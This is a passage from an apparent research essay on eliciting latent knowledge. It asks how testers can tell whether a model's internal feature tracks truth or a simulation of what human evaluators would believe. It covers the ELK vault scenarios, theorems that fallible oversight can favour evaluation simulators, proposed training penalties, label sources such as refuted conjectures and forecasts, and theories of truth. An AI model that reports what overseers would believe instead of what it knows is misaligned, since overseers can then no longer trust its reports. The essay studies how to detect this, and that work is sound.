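A recent method gives its labeler an advantage similar to the operator's. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to take on an honest persona that reveals what the model knows. If a reviewer who saw only the model's output could produce the training data, the persona's easiest strategy would be to simulate that reviewer. The data therefore come from another model that sees both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and knows which led to each response. This rules out a simulator of the reviewer who sees only the output,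 but a simulator of a reviewer who also knows the instructions would still fit the data.

In the next round, the builder tries to improve human understanding by having AI assistants do scientific research and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest. Once people know about the transistors, an operator can stage attacks that exploit them and label the footage correctly. A reporter limited to the old human concepts gets these cases wrong.

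The reporter that remains this time uses the best model of the world that people could come to understand. This model may still lack some of the information the predictor uses, because the builder wants a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The predictor may then use information that no assistant can explain within the computation limit, and an attack could exploit some of that information.

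The builder's last proposal skips the explanations. A search looks for the change to people's model of the world that would let them make the best predictions, and people adopt the result. This excludes the simulator that survived the previous proposal, because the search can find models that scientific research would not have reached with the same resources.

But the model that predicts best may not contain anything corresponding to a diamond. Someone who adopted it could calculate what the camera will show without being able to tell whether the diamond is on the pedestal, so they couldn't label that question. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation we live in. People might eventually match parts of the code to familiar objects, and the right match might be obvious once they found it, but it is hard to say in general how they would recognize it. If they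 accept any match whose answers look right to them, they will also accept a human simulator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to avoid settling for any one labeling procedure. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and conditions the model on that quality. After training, the method aims for the answers of an "ideal" evaluator. If the model treats an ideal evaluator as one who is never wrong, it should give its own best estimate of the truth. If it treats the ideal as a more careful version of the evaluators it has seen, it will simulate that evaluator instead. The training labels fit both interpretations, because none of them came from an ideal evaluator.

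### What Friedl and colleagues prove

The argument also has a formal version. Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables that include an agent's decisions and rewards. In their code-review example, one variable is whether a program is correct, another is the evaluator's verdict, and a third is the model's answer. The model gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 when it doesn't. Two theorems describe what can go wrong:

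- **Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible expected reward is an evaluation simulator.
- **Theorem 5.2.** If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well.

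Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 programs. She catches every bug that makes a program crash but misses all timing bugs, which appear only when two processes change the same file at once. An honest model that can spot both kinds of bug reports whether each program is faulty, while a simulator reports whether the reviewer would call it faulty.

| Programs and labels | Labels the honest model matches | Labels the simulator matches |
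|---|---|---|
| No timing bugs, and every label is correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 programs have timing bugs, and the reviewer approves them all | 950 | 1,000 |
| No timing bugs, but the reviewer clicks the wrong button 50 times at random | 950 | 950 |

If the training programs contain no timing bugs and every label is correct, the two models get the same score. They first differ when someone gives them a program with a timing bug. This is the situation in Theorem 5.2. If the training set includes timing bugs, the honest model loses 50 points by reporting them, so training for the highest score rules it out, as Theorem 5.1 states.

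The random clicks favor neither model because neither can predict them. A mistake is learnable only if the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given what the agent can observe. Label errors therefore help the simulator only when they follow a pattern, like the reviewer's blind spot for timing bugs.

The proof of Theorem 5.2 compares two goals, matching the truth and matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same answers satisfy both goals. An agent that tries to match the evaluator everywhere will therefore get a perfect score in training. An indifferent training method could produce any agent with a perfect score, including this one.

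The proof depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem doesn't give the probability of producing the simulator, which could be likely or very unlikely. Real training methods usually favor some solutions over others that score equally well. If developers knew that a method favored honest agents, the theorem would not apply to it.

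Theorem 5.1 needs further assumptions because it builds on an earlier result about what capable agents must learn about their environments. It holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision, the best decision depends on what the environment is like, and the decision affects the reward only directly, so it wouldn't cover, for example, an assistant whose warnings lead an engineer to fix the code before anyone scores the answer. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need these assumptions.

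The framework also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so it does not cover the problem in the builder's last round, where the best predictive model has no variable for diamonds. Friedl and colleagues point out that it is then unclear what an honest answer would be.

Theorem 5.2 applies to choosing between features by counting the labels they match, because this training method uses only the features' outputs. But a tester can also look at how the model computes each feature and how complicated a probe has to be to read it. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback during training.

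### Why truth might be simpler than its simulators

Paul Christiano, who led the work on the diamond-vault report, argued in a reply to Burns's 2022 proposal that a search for a simple probe should find truth before it finds what will look true to a person. If a model represents truth linearly, a probe needs only a weighted sum of the activations to read it. Calculating what will look true to a person seems much more complicated, because it involves working out what the person knows and what they would conclude. Christiano expected stricter consistency checks to rule out anything in between.

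Simplicity matters here because tied labels, however many there are, don't change the initial odds between two candidates. One common approach halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If a simulator takes 20 more bits to describe than truth, the odds start at about a million to one in favor of truth.

But the comparison depends on what the model has already computed. In the stories about Noor the barista, Zhu and colleagues found linear directions for a character's beliefs as well as for the facts. If a model computes what an expert believes whenever it reads a statement, a probe can read that belief with a weighted sum too, just as simply as it reads the truth. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar possibility for the vault. The predictor needs a good model of human behavior anyway, so the reporter could reuse it to simulate a person.

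Simplicity therefore counts only against simulators that the model would not otherwise compute. Someone who checks for all hundred software flaws is probably one of these, because few texts depend on that person's conclusions. The model probably would compute the typical reader anyway, but labels can rule that reader out. The relevant expert is the hardest to rule out. Experts' opinions help to predict a lot of text, so a model may well represent them simply, and experts also write most of the labels.

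### When the simulator is simpler or faster

The report on the vault gives several reasons why simplicity might not favor truth. The direct translator works like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons. If the predictor is small, the dictionary should be shorter than the model of a person. But as the predictor grows, the dictionary may keep getting longer while the model of a person stays the same size. For example, a predictor that represents only atoms needs a longer definition of "person" than one that represents solid bodies, and a predictor that represents only physical fields may need an even longer one.

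Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes according to three simple rules. They imagine people in this world who see only the number of live cells in each large block and infer objects from changes in those numbers. One object, called D, has five cells and moves diagonally. The translator has to contain the exact arrangement of live cells that makes up a D. If a D had a million cells instead of five, this arrangement would take far longer to describe, but the people's rule that it moves diagonally would hardly change. The simulator could then be simpler than the translator, even though the world follows only three rules.

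Penalizing slow reporters is more promising. The translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the footage. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking up the answer could be slow, and simulating the person's reasoning might be faster. To favor the translator, the training questions would have to involve inferences that the predictor has already made but that are hard for the simulator. A coded message wouldn't help if neither the simulator nor the predictor can break the code. Christiano and colleagues think a clever enough set of questions might work, and they consider this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones.

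Another proposal is to penalize reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show, and the simulator needs the footage. But sometimes the predictor can compute what a person will believe before it can compute what is true. Suppose a skilled robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the tampering succeeds, the observer is certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter penalized for using later stages could stop there and report that the diamond is safe, even if the robber then steals it.

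A consistency check may reveal the simulator without any labels. Suppose the vault's actions sometimes include a pattern that people can see but don't understand. When the pattern is present, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to successful tampering and 1% to a successful defense of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe in about half the cases. People think tampering and a successful defense are equally unlikely, so a simulator of their reasoning divides its probability about equally between the two explanations whenever the diamond looks safe. Over many cases, it reports each about 25% of the time but hardly ever both, whereas unrelated events with those frequencies would occur together about 6% of the time.

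This suspicious pattern comes from the simulator's method of inferring causes from footage, and the translator would not produce it. But a bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappears. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone could determine the truth. It is less clear whether cheating would be easier than honest translation.

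According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest in early 2022 attracted 197 proposals for separating the translator from the simulator, and 32 won prizes. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters for giving different answers in two situations with identical footage, as the translator does when only one of them involves a theft. A simulator can imitate this by choosing at random among the stories that fit the footage, using the predictor's activations as its source of random numbers.

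Another proposal was to penalize sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a picture of it, and puts the screen up faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, although the tenth attempt is almost the same as the ninth. The translator reports a theft every time. But the predictor might store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the activations but greatly changes the facts. The translator's answers would then change suddenly too, and the Alignment Research Center had found no definition of a small change that avoids this problem.

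These counterexamples describe predictors that could exist and are used to find methods that work in every case, so they don't show that language models are like this. The simplicity argument succeeds only if a model represents the answer to the question in a simple form and the simulators that fit the labels are more complicated. Christiano thought this more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level. He was less sure about models that understand things people don't, and about systems that never learn from human language, such as a program that plays Go.

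Evidence from current models supports the first of these conditions best on easy questions. In the arithmetic tests by Poulis and colleagues, correct and incorrect equations overlapped more when the calculation was longer. A more capable model may represent harder answers just as simply, but a probe's success on easy questions is weak evidence that it does. The best-informed simulator also gets the easy questions right, so simplicity can break the tie only if truth is still simple to read on much harder ones.

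## Labels that no present-day human judgment supplied

To show that a feature doesn't track what today's experts believe, a tester needs labels from a source other than those experts, such as a clinical trial, an event, a record or a proof. The test also needs questions that the experts get wrong or are unsure about, and the model has to do better on them. If the model shares the experts' mistake, a correct label counts equally against the hypothesis that the feature tracks the model's own belief and the hypothesis that it tracks a simulation of the experts.

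"Today's experts" also needs a date. A model learns about experts from its training data, so it will usually represent experts as they were in the month the data ended. If they change their minds a year later, the feature will still track their old view.

### Medical practices that trials overturned

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs such as flecainide to suppress extra heartbeats. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. Then a large trial compared the drugs with a placebo, and more patients died on the drugs. Cardiologists before the trial would have called the statement "Flecainide saves the lives of heart-attack survivors who have extra heartbeats" true, but its correct label, based on the trial's count of deaths, is false.

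In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 3,000 trials and found 396 cases in which an established practice was no better than an older or lesser one.

The list takes a tester very little effort to use, but current models have probably been trained on text about many of these reversals, and current doctors have probably read about them too. A feature that matches the labels could therefore easily track the beliefs of a cardiologist in 2026, though not those of one in 1987.

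To rule out that the feature tracks the beliefs of a 2026 cardiologist, a tester needs reversals published after the model's training data ended. The review covered up to 15 years of each journal, so someone who watched the same three journals might collect a few dozen a year. Even then, the model will have been trained on the same small studies and confidently worded textbooks that the doctors read, and may well have reached the same conclusion. If so, a feature that tracks the model's own belief would be wrong about the same claims as the experts.

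Like the list of psychology myths, a list of reversals needs balancing, in this case with trials that confirmed what doctors already believed.

### Events after the training data end

A forecasting question, such as who will win next spring's election, gets its label from the event itself, because nobody can look up the result beforehand. The model can't have read the answer if the event happens after its training data end. The main drawback is having to wait for the event.

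The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

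If a model's forecasts are as accurate as the professionals', a feature's overall accuracy can't show which set of forecasts it tracks. But the professionals' forecasts are on record, so a tester can find the questions where the feature and the professionals favor different outcomes.

Suppose the professionals give their favored outcome a 70% probability on these questions, and are right 70% of the time when nothing else is known. If the feature is just a noisy copy of their view, it disagrees with them only by accident and should be right in 30% of those disagreements. If it tracks an equally good independent estimate, it should be right in about half of them. Each disagreement in which the feature is right then multiplies the odds in favor of an independent estimate by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, and each one in which it is wrong multiplies them by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.7. Reaching odds of 1,000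 to 1 would take about 80 disagreements on average. If the two sides disagree on one question in ten, the tester needs about 800 questions.

This would show that the feature doesn't track those professionals' beliefs, but it wouldn't show that the feature tracks the model's, because someone who read the same news more carefully might make the same forecasts.

An outcome is also a poor label for a single forecast. A forecaster who gives events an 80% chance should be wrong one time in five, so a tester who counts every miss as an error will reject good estimates. The factor of 19 per label from the popular-myth test doesn't apply here.

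The bots' standing relative to human forecasters also doesn't transfer to a feature. Wilson's team consisted of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. The top four individual forecasters were all human. Forecasting bots typically search for news and reason at length before they answer, which a model doesn't do while it reads a single statement.

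### Facts that a writer recorded

Some labels already exist, and people are bad at guessing them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the task on which the model far outperformed people was to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. The labels came from what the bloggers reported about themselves.

The five annotators were 60% accurate on 100 test pairs and 53.8% accurate on another 48. A consistency check would not have detected their errors, because they never chose both posts in a pair as the one more likely to be a man's.

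The method that brought the model to 80% accuracy searches for a set of labels in which no two contradict each other and the model can predict each one from the rest. It then trains the model on those labels. This matched the accuracy of training on the bloggers' real answers. Using the annotators' labels as examples brought out less of the model's ability.

A tester could turn this into a test of features by showing a model two posts followed by "A man wrote the first post." Suppose a feature for the typical reader's belief would match the record 60% of the time, and a feature for the model's belief 80%. Each match then multiplies the odds that the feature tracks the model's belief by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and each mismatch halves them. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about 75 pairs on average. A popular-myth test with a noisy feature needs only 11 labels, but the records are plentiful and the tester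 doesn't have to wait for anything to happen.

These labels rule out people who judge badly from the text, but not every expert. The study had five annotators and did not include a linguist who had counted how often men and women use particular words across thousands of posts. Such a linguist might also reach 80%.

The labels can't rule out that a feature tracks the beliefs of the text's author, because the author supplied them. A feature that tracks what each blogger believes about their own gender predicts the record perfectly, and it predicts better than the truth does in any cases where a blogger misremembered or misread the form.

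The blog collection dates from 2006 and researchers use it widely, so a model's training data may include some of the posts alongside their authors' profiles. The model's accuracy on those posts would then come from memorization. New texts from people who agree to answer a few private questions would avoid this problem, at some expense.

The text also has to contain evidence about the recorded fact. In another experiment, the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun and asked which poem in each pair was better. Their method did no better than guessing, because the model had no information about this preference. Someone who used the recorded preferences as labels would reject every feature in the model without learning whose beliefs any of them tracks.

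### Conjectures that fell in late 2026

Some labels from mathematics are close to certain, and in October 2026 new ones contradicted what specialists believed. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. A similar hypothesis held that the exponent could not fall below 3 for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network.

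Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm behind the refutation, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

No experiment would have exposed the specialists' mistake. If we ignore constant factors, an algorithm with the new exponent for 3SUM becomes twice as fast as the textbook one only when n^0.0008 reaches 2. That requires a list of 2^1250 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

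Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note that the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote about two years before the refutation and left unpublished. He called both hypotheses "widely believed" and said he believed them too. His reasons were that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, and that it was "just my opinion". He regretted that no theorem made either hypothesis more compelling.

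Gasarch published the note only after the refutation, so earlier evidence is better. In *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (February 2026) called the 3SUM hypothesis central to their field and a long-standing barrier. One of those colleagues, Vassilevska Williams, co-wrote the refutation eight months later. Researchers had also built on these hypotheses for decades. According to Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), work on graph algorithms had relied on the difficulty of all-pairs shortest paths since at least the early 2000s.

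A researcher can work out what follows from a hypothesis without being sure of it, so building on a hypothesis is weaker evidence of belief than stating a belief in it. Nobody seems to have polled the field, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many had come to regard a third problem, to which both of these reduce, as one of the most reliably hard in the field. It is fair to record the consensus of September 2026 as "no such algorithm exists".

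The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a different case. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, like a cube, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the most edges one may need to follow to get from one corner to another. The conjecture said that the diameter never exceeds some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI released a disproof in November 2026.

Before the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was settled, researchers did not agree on whether it was true. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some expected it to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026) writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that an open online collaboration he ran in 2010 had tried to prove or disprove it.

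### What a proof removes and what it leaves

The statements "Some algorithm solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps" and "The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false" are both labeled true. This example assumes that one such label in 1,000 is wrong, that a feature always gives its candidate's answer, and that a feature for an unsure candidate is equally likely to fall above or below 0.5. If the feature under test marks a statement true, the odds change as follows.

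| Candidate | Answer on 3SUM | Odds of truth over this candidate | Answer on Hirsch | Odds of truth over this candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist consensus, September 2026 | False | 999 to 1 | Unsure | 2 to 1 |
| Specialist consensus, December 2026 | True | 1 to 1 | True | 1 to 1 |
| Idealized human | True | 1 to 1 | True | 1 to 1 |
| Truth | True | – | True | – |

The 3SUM label nearly rules out the September specialists as the people whose beliefs the feature tracks. The Hirsch label barely counts as evidence against them, because a feature that tracks an unsure person's beliefs has an even chance of matching the label.

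Neither label can separate the idealized human's beliefs from the truth. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a person with unlimited time and paper could check the same steps. This is true of any proof that a machine can check, so collecting more proof labels wouldn't help. The smallest polytope in the disproof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to a chatbot that Huiberts asked. Nobody could write down the coordinates of a single corner, but the argument about the polytope is finite, so the idealized human could still check it.

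A more certain label also helps only a little when most of the noise comes from the feature. If a feature matches its candidate only 80% of the time, agreement with a label that is wrong once in 1,000 multiplies the odds by about 4, compared with 3.3 for a label that is wrong once in 20.

The larger difficulty is finding a model to test. A model whose training data ended in September 2026 was trained on decades of papers that treat 3SUM as hard, so its own best estimate is probably that a statement claiming a faster algorithm exists is false. Even a model that could find the algorithm by working on the problem might not represent the answer while processing one sentence. A model trained in December has training data about the proof, but the specialists described in that data have also changed their minds.

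The tester could put the proof in the September model's prompt and see whether the feature changes. If it does, the feature doesn't track specialists who never saw the proof. But it might track a specialist who has just read the prompt, a modest version of the idealized human.

Gasarch counted 15 to 20 problems that are equivalent to 3SUM for this purpose, so one algorithm speeds up all of them. Labeling a separate statement about each problem would therefore count one mistake by the specialists many times.

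Lean checks a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the English sentence means the same thing. An October result shows how the two can differ. Under the exponential time hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying logical conditions on n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI paper that refutes the hypothesis, together with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but a tester who writes the paper's exact bound into a statement is relying on the paper, not on Lean.

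Refuted conjectures, like medical reversals, need to be balanced with examples that held up. Gasarch notes that the Unique Games Conjecture, another of his favorite assumptions about which problems are hard, turned out to be true. Kalai provides a similar pair. The OpenAI release that disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture also proved the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns that must appear in large collections of sets. Another of Kalai's collaborations had failed to settle that conjecture.

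### Questions to which people should answer "I don't know"

Burns's test for telling a human feature from the model's own belief needs no labels. It uses questions that the model can answer and no person can. On these questions, the human feature should be near 0.5 and the model's belief should be close to 0 or 1, so the confident feature is the one to keep.

One reader of the proposal objected that a simulated human might be confident on exactly the questions where the two features disagree. People who think they have all the relevant evidence, like the observer of the vault, don't answer "I don't know", even when someone is deceiving them.

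The 3SUM hypothesis is an example of this that involves no deceiver. In September 2026, nobody could prove or refute it, but specialists firmly believed it. A feature that tracked their beliefs would have been near 0 on "3SUM has a faster algorithm", and Burns's test would have misclassified that feature as the model's belief.

Burns replied that the tester can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion. The objector agreed that this might work. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture would have been a good choice, since most researchers would not have bet on it. So the test doesn't require correct answers, but it still needs evidence about how sure people are, which takes a survey or at least someone who knows the field.

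It may also matter whom the tester asks. In a Computational Complexity (2018) post, Lance Fortnow discusses whether P equals NP, which roughly asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams had put the probability that P equals NP at 20%, which Fortnow thought was nearly 20 percentage points too high. Neither man's estimate was 50%, even though the question was unresolved.

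The test also needs questions the model can answer. Neither people nor the model can answer a question about the 10³⁰th digit of π, so the features for human belief and model belief should both be near 0.5, and the test can't tell them apart. The blog posts are more promising because people do only slightly better than chance on them, while the model does much better. But an average accuracy of 60% doesn't show that people feel unsure. The study recorded which post the annotators picked, but not how confident they were.

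A confident feature may not track anyone's belief, either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that common probes are often confident even about invented towns, and such a probe could pass Burns's test. A tester can screen for this by including invented towns among the questions. Only a feature that is confident on the hard questions and unsure about the invented towns should be called the model's belief. A few labels from recorded facts would then show whether its confidence is justified.

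Even a careful version of the test assumes that "what a human would say" means what some existing human would say. Someone with unlimited time would have worked through the possibilities until they disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, instead of answering "I don't know". A feature that tracked their verdict would show as much confidence as the model's belief. To distinguish that feature from the model's belief, the tester would need a question that the model can answer but that a person could not settle with any amount of study, which rules out theorems with machine-checked proofs.

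## Would an idealized human's beliefs converge on truth?

Even labels from proofs match the idealized human's beliefs as well as they match the truth, so they can't show which of the two a feature tracks. If this person would eventually get every question right, a tester who chose the feature for the idealized human's beliefs by mistake would still get correct answers.

Since the 19th century, some philosophers have proposed that "true" just means what people would believe after enough inquiry. If they are right, an idealized human who matches the inquirer in their theory can't be mistaken.

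### Truth as what inquiry would conclude

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce considers scientists who measure the speed of light in different ways. One studies the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others compare electrical measurements. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each scientist improves his method. Peirce expected the same of all scientific research. He defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

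This seems to make reality depend on what people think. Peirce replied that it depends only on what inquiry would eventually conclude, which nobody can choose. Humans could hold a false belief until they died out, and another species that investigated for long enough would still arrive at the true one.

Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, quotes a version of this passage that calls convergence a "great law", while another version calls it a "great hope". "Hope" seems more accurate, since a few successes don't show that investigators would agree on every question. Peirce's scientists also keep taking new measurements, while the idealized human specified earlier has read everything ever published but can't gather new evidence. So even if Peirce was right, his conclusion applies to someone better informed than that human.

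In 1981 Hilary Putnam, whose changing views Wright traces, suggested that a statement is true if people would have good grounds for it under ideal conditions. These conditions are an idealization, like a frictionless surface, and nobody can reach them. Putnam did not predict that people will ever agree. He later explained that he had never meant a single situation that was ideal for judging every statement. For "There is a chair in my study", good conditions would be looking around the study with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head.

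A person in a library is in a poor position to judge that statement, no matter how much time they have. In the notation f(h, i, q), the information i can vary with the statement q under Putnam's theory, but our specification of the idealized human uses the same i for every statement.

Wright's own proposal, superassertibility, does not require ideal conditions. Under the definition quoted in Hoffmann's *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, a statement is superassertible if someone could have grounds for it that would survive any amount of scrutiny and any further information. People in 1050 might have had reasonable grounds for thinking the Earth was flat, but those grounds did not survive.

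Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that a verdict can survive all further inquiry and still be wrong, because many tests are fallible even under ideal conditions. Suppose a perfectly conducted blood test gives the wrong result once in a thousand times, and the laboratory then destroys the sample. If no other evidence exists, nothing will ever overturn a wrong result. *Superassertibility and the Equivalence Schema* (2007) raises a more basic problem. A word that means "true" should make "It is true that P" equivalent to "P", and the paper argues that Wright fails to prove that superassertibility does this.

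### A guarantee that depends on the prior

Probability theory comes closer to proving convergence. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to everything the agent thinks might be true, and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Write P for the prior and Eₙ for the first n pieces of evidence. Then

P(q | Eₙ) → 1 if q is true, and P(q | Eₙ) → 0 if q is false.

The agent's own prior assigns this probability one, provided that the total evidence, if it continued forever, would settle q. Joseph Doob proved a version of this theorem in 1949, and Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved one in 1982 for statements in a formal language. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* uses Paul Lévy's 1937 version, in which the evidence is an endless sequence of zeros and ones.

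The proof relies on the fact that a coherent agent can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If they expect their credence tomorrow to be 0.8 on average, it should already be 0.8 today. A number between 0 and 1 that moves in this way converges with probability 1. If the total evidence determines whether q is true, the credence converges to q's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

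For example, suppose a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and the agent starts out thinking that heads and tails are equally likely to be the favored side. Each head doubles the agent's odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. If the coin does favor heads, then after 60 tosses there will be about 20 more heads than tails, and the agent's odds will be about a million to one.

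The condition about total evidence excludes many questions. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) adds the question of whether this coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses provide no evidence about that, so an agent who gives each a probability of one-third, whichever side the coin favors, will still do so after a billion tosses.

The phrase "by the agent's own prior" weakens the guarantee further. Someone who starts out certain that a coin has a one-third chance of landing heads will never learn otherwise, yet they give probability one to reaching the truth because they are certain they already have it. Zaffora Blando explains that the theorem shows that a coherent agent can't doubt their own ability to learn from experience, but doesn't show from the outside that Bayesian learning is reliable.

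An agent that watches repeated flips of a coin is practically certain to converge on the coin's true bias, whatever it is, if its prior gives some probability to every range of possible biases. This is no longer true for a process with infinitely many possible outcomes, where an agent with a typical prior fails to converge on the truth when a typical hypothesis is true.

"Typical" has a technical meaning in this result, which also matters to Belot's main objection. Suppose someone reveals a sequence of zeros and ones one digit at a time, and the agent has to judge whether the digits are all zeros from some point on. No finite number of digits can settle this. If the agent is open-minded in Belot's sense, then whatever digits they have seen so far, some further digits would raise their credence to at least a half, and others would lower it below a half. An opponent could therefore show zeros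 until the agent's credence reaches a half, then add ones until it falls below a half, and repeat this forever.

The agent never settles on an answer when given such a sequence. Belot proves that typical sequences have this effect, although the agent must assign probability zero to encountering one. He considers this a kind of arrogance that Bayesian theory requires.

A sequence is typical in this sense if it belongs to a set that is topologically large. This doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities, so typical sequences aren't necessarily likely. For example, sequences in which half the digits are ones in the long run are atypical, even though a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Belot's result therefore shows that a reasonable agent's certainty of success is weak evidence that it will succeed. It doesn't show that the agent will probably fail.

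Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that Bayesians can be humble if they drop countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without this rule, an agent may admit that they could fail to converge on the truth. But failure can then be severe. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) gives a condition under which an agent's credence in a falsehood approaches certainty, and the agent can't tell this from becoming certain of a truth.

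Zaffora Blando keeps the usual rules and asks which questions cause the problem. For several natural classes of question, convergence is typical in Belot's sense and also has probability one under the agent's prior. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which convergence is not typical in that sense.

The idealized human's library is also finite, while the theorem concerns the limit of an endless stream of evidence. When the evidence is fixed, two careful readers with different priors can disagree forever. The Bayesian approach leaves the choice of prior largely open, as *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) points out, and the prior's influence fades with more information only under certain conditions.

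The theorem also assumes the agent already knows all of logic, because a coherent prior gives every provable statement a probability of one. Such an agent would have known from the start that the 3SUM hypothesis was false. The idealized human needs unlimited time mainly to work out logical consequences like this one, and the theorem doesn't guarantee success.

### Evidence that no longer exists

Peirce anticipated the objection that many facts of history can never be recovered, such as the contents of the lost books of the ancients. He replied that nobody can be sure what science will discover in ten thousand years, let alone a billion. He noted that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what distant stars are made of.

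Scientists could find out what stars are made of because starlight carries that information and still reaches the Earth. The example therefore doesn't show that enough research would settle every question. If no trace remains of the number of hairs on Caesar's head, another billion years of research won't reveal it.

Putnam came to accept that there are some truths we cannot establish. His example was "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe", about a woman whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893. In his later view, if the statement is true, it is true because she killed them, whether or not anyone can establish that she did.

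Wright replies that such examples don't break the link between truth and what a well-placed person would believe. An eyewitness, or Borden herself, was best placed to judge the statement. Nobody today can be in that position, but a person who had been would have known whether the statement was true.

This reply saves the theory by choosing a different human for each statement, but taken far enough, it makes the theory empty. Wright warns that if "sufficiently good" conditions mean whatever it takes to be right, nobody has any reason to disagree with the theory, even philosophers who think truth has nothing to do with belief. The same problem affects tests of a language model's features. If an idealized human has whatever evidence it takes to be right, their beliefs match the truth by definition, so it would be impossible and pointless to rule out that a feature tracks those beliefs rather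 than truth.

Hoffmann gives examples of statements for which it is harder to find anyone well placed to know the truth, such as a statement about exactly how much matter of a certain type a black hole contains. Nothing that enters a black hole can come back out, so no outside observer could ever check. He also uses the position and momentum of a quantum particle, which no one can measure exactly at the same time. That example is weaker because, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the particle has no exact values to know.

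When evidence is missing, the idealized human may be misled rather than unsure. Suppose a complete theory of how life begins implies a 97% chance that Earth has the only intelligent life in the universe. If a distant galaxy contains intelligent life and no signal from it can ever reach us, the idealized human will confidently believe a falsehood despite reasoning perfectly. Wright discusses Putnam's version of this case. He concludes that it would refute his account if there were too little information, even in principle, for any theory to settle the question, or if even the best possible theory could support the wrong answer through bad luck. Such bad luck seems quite possible.

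### Truths that nobody could know

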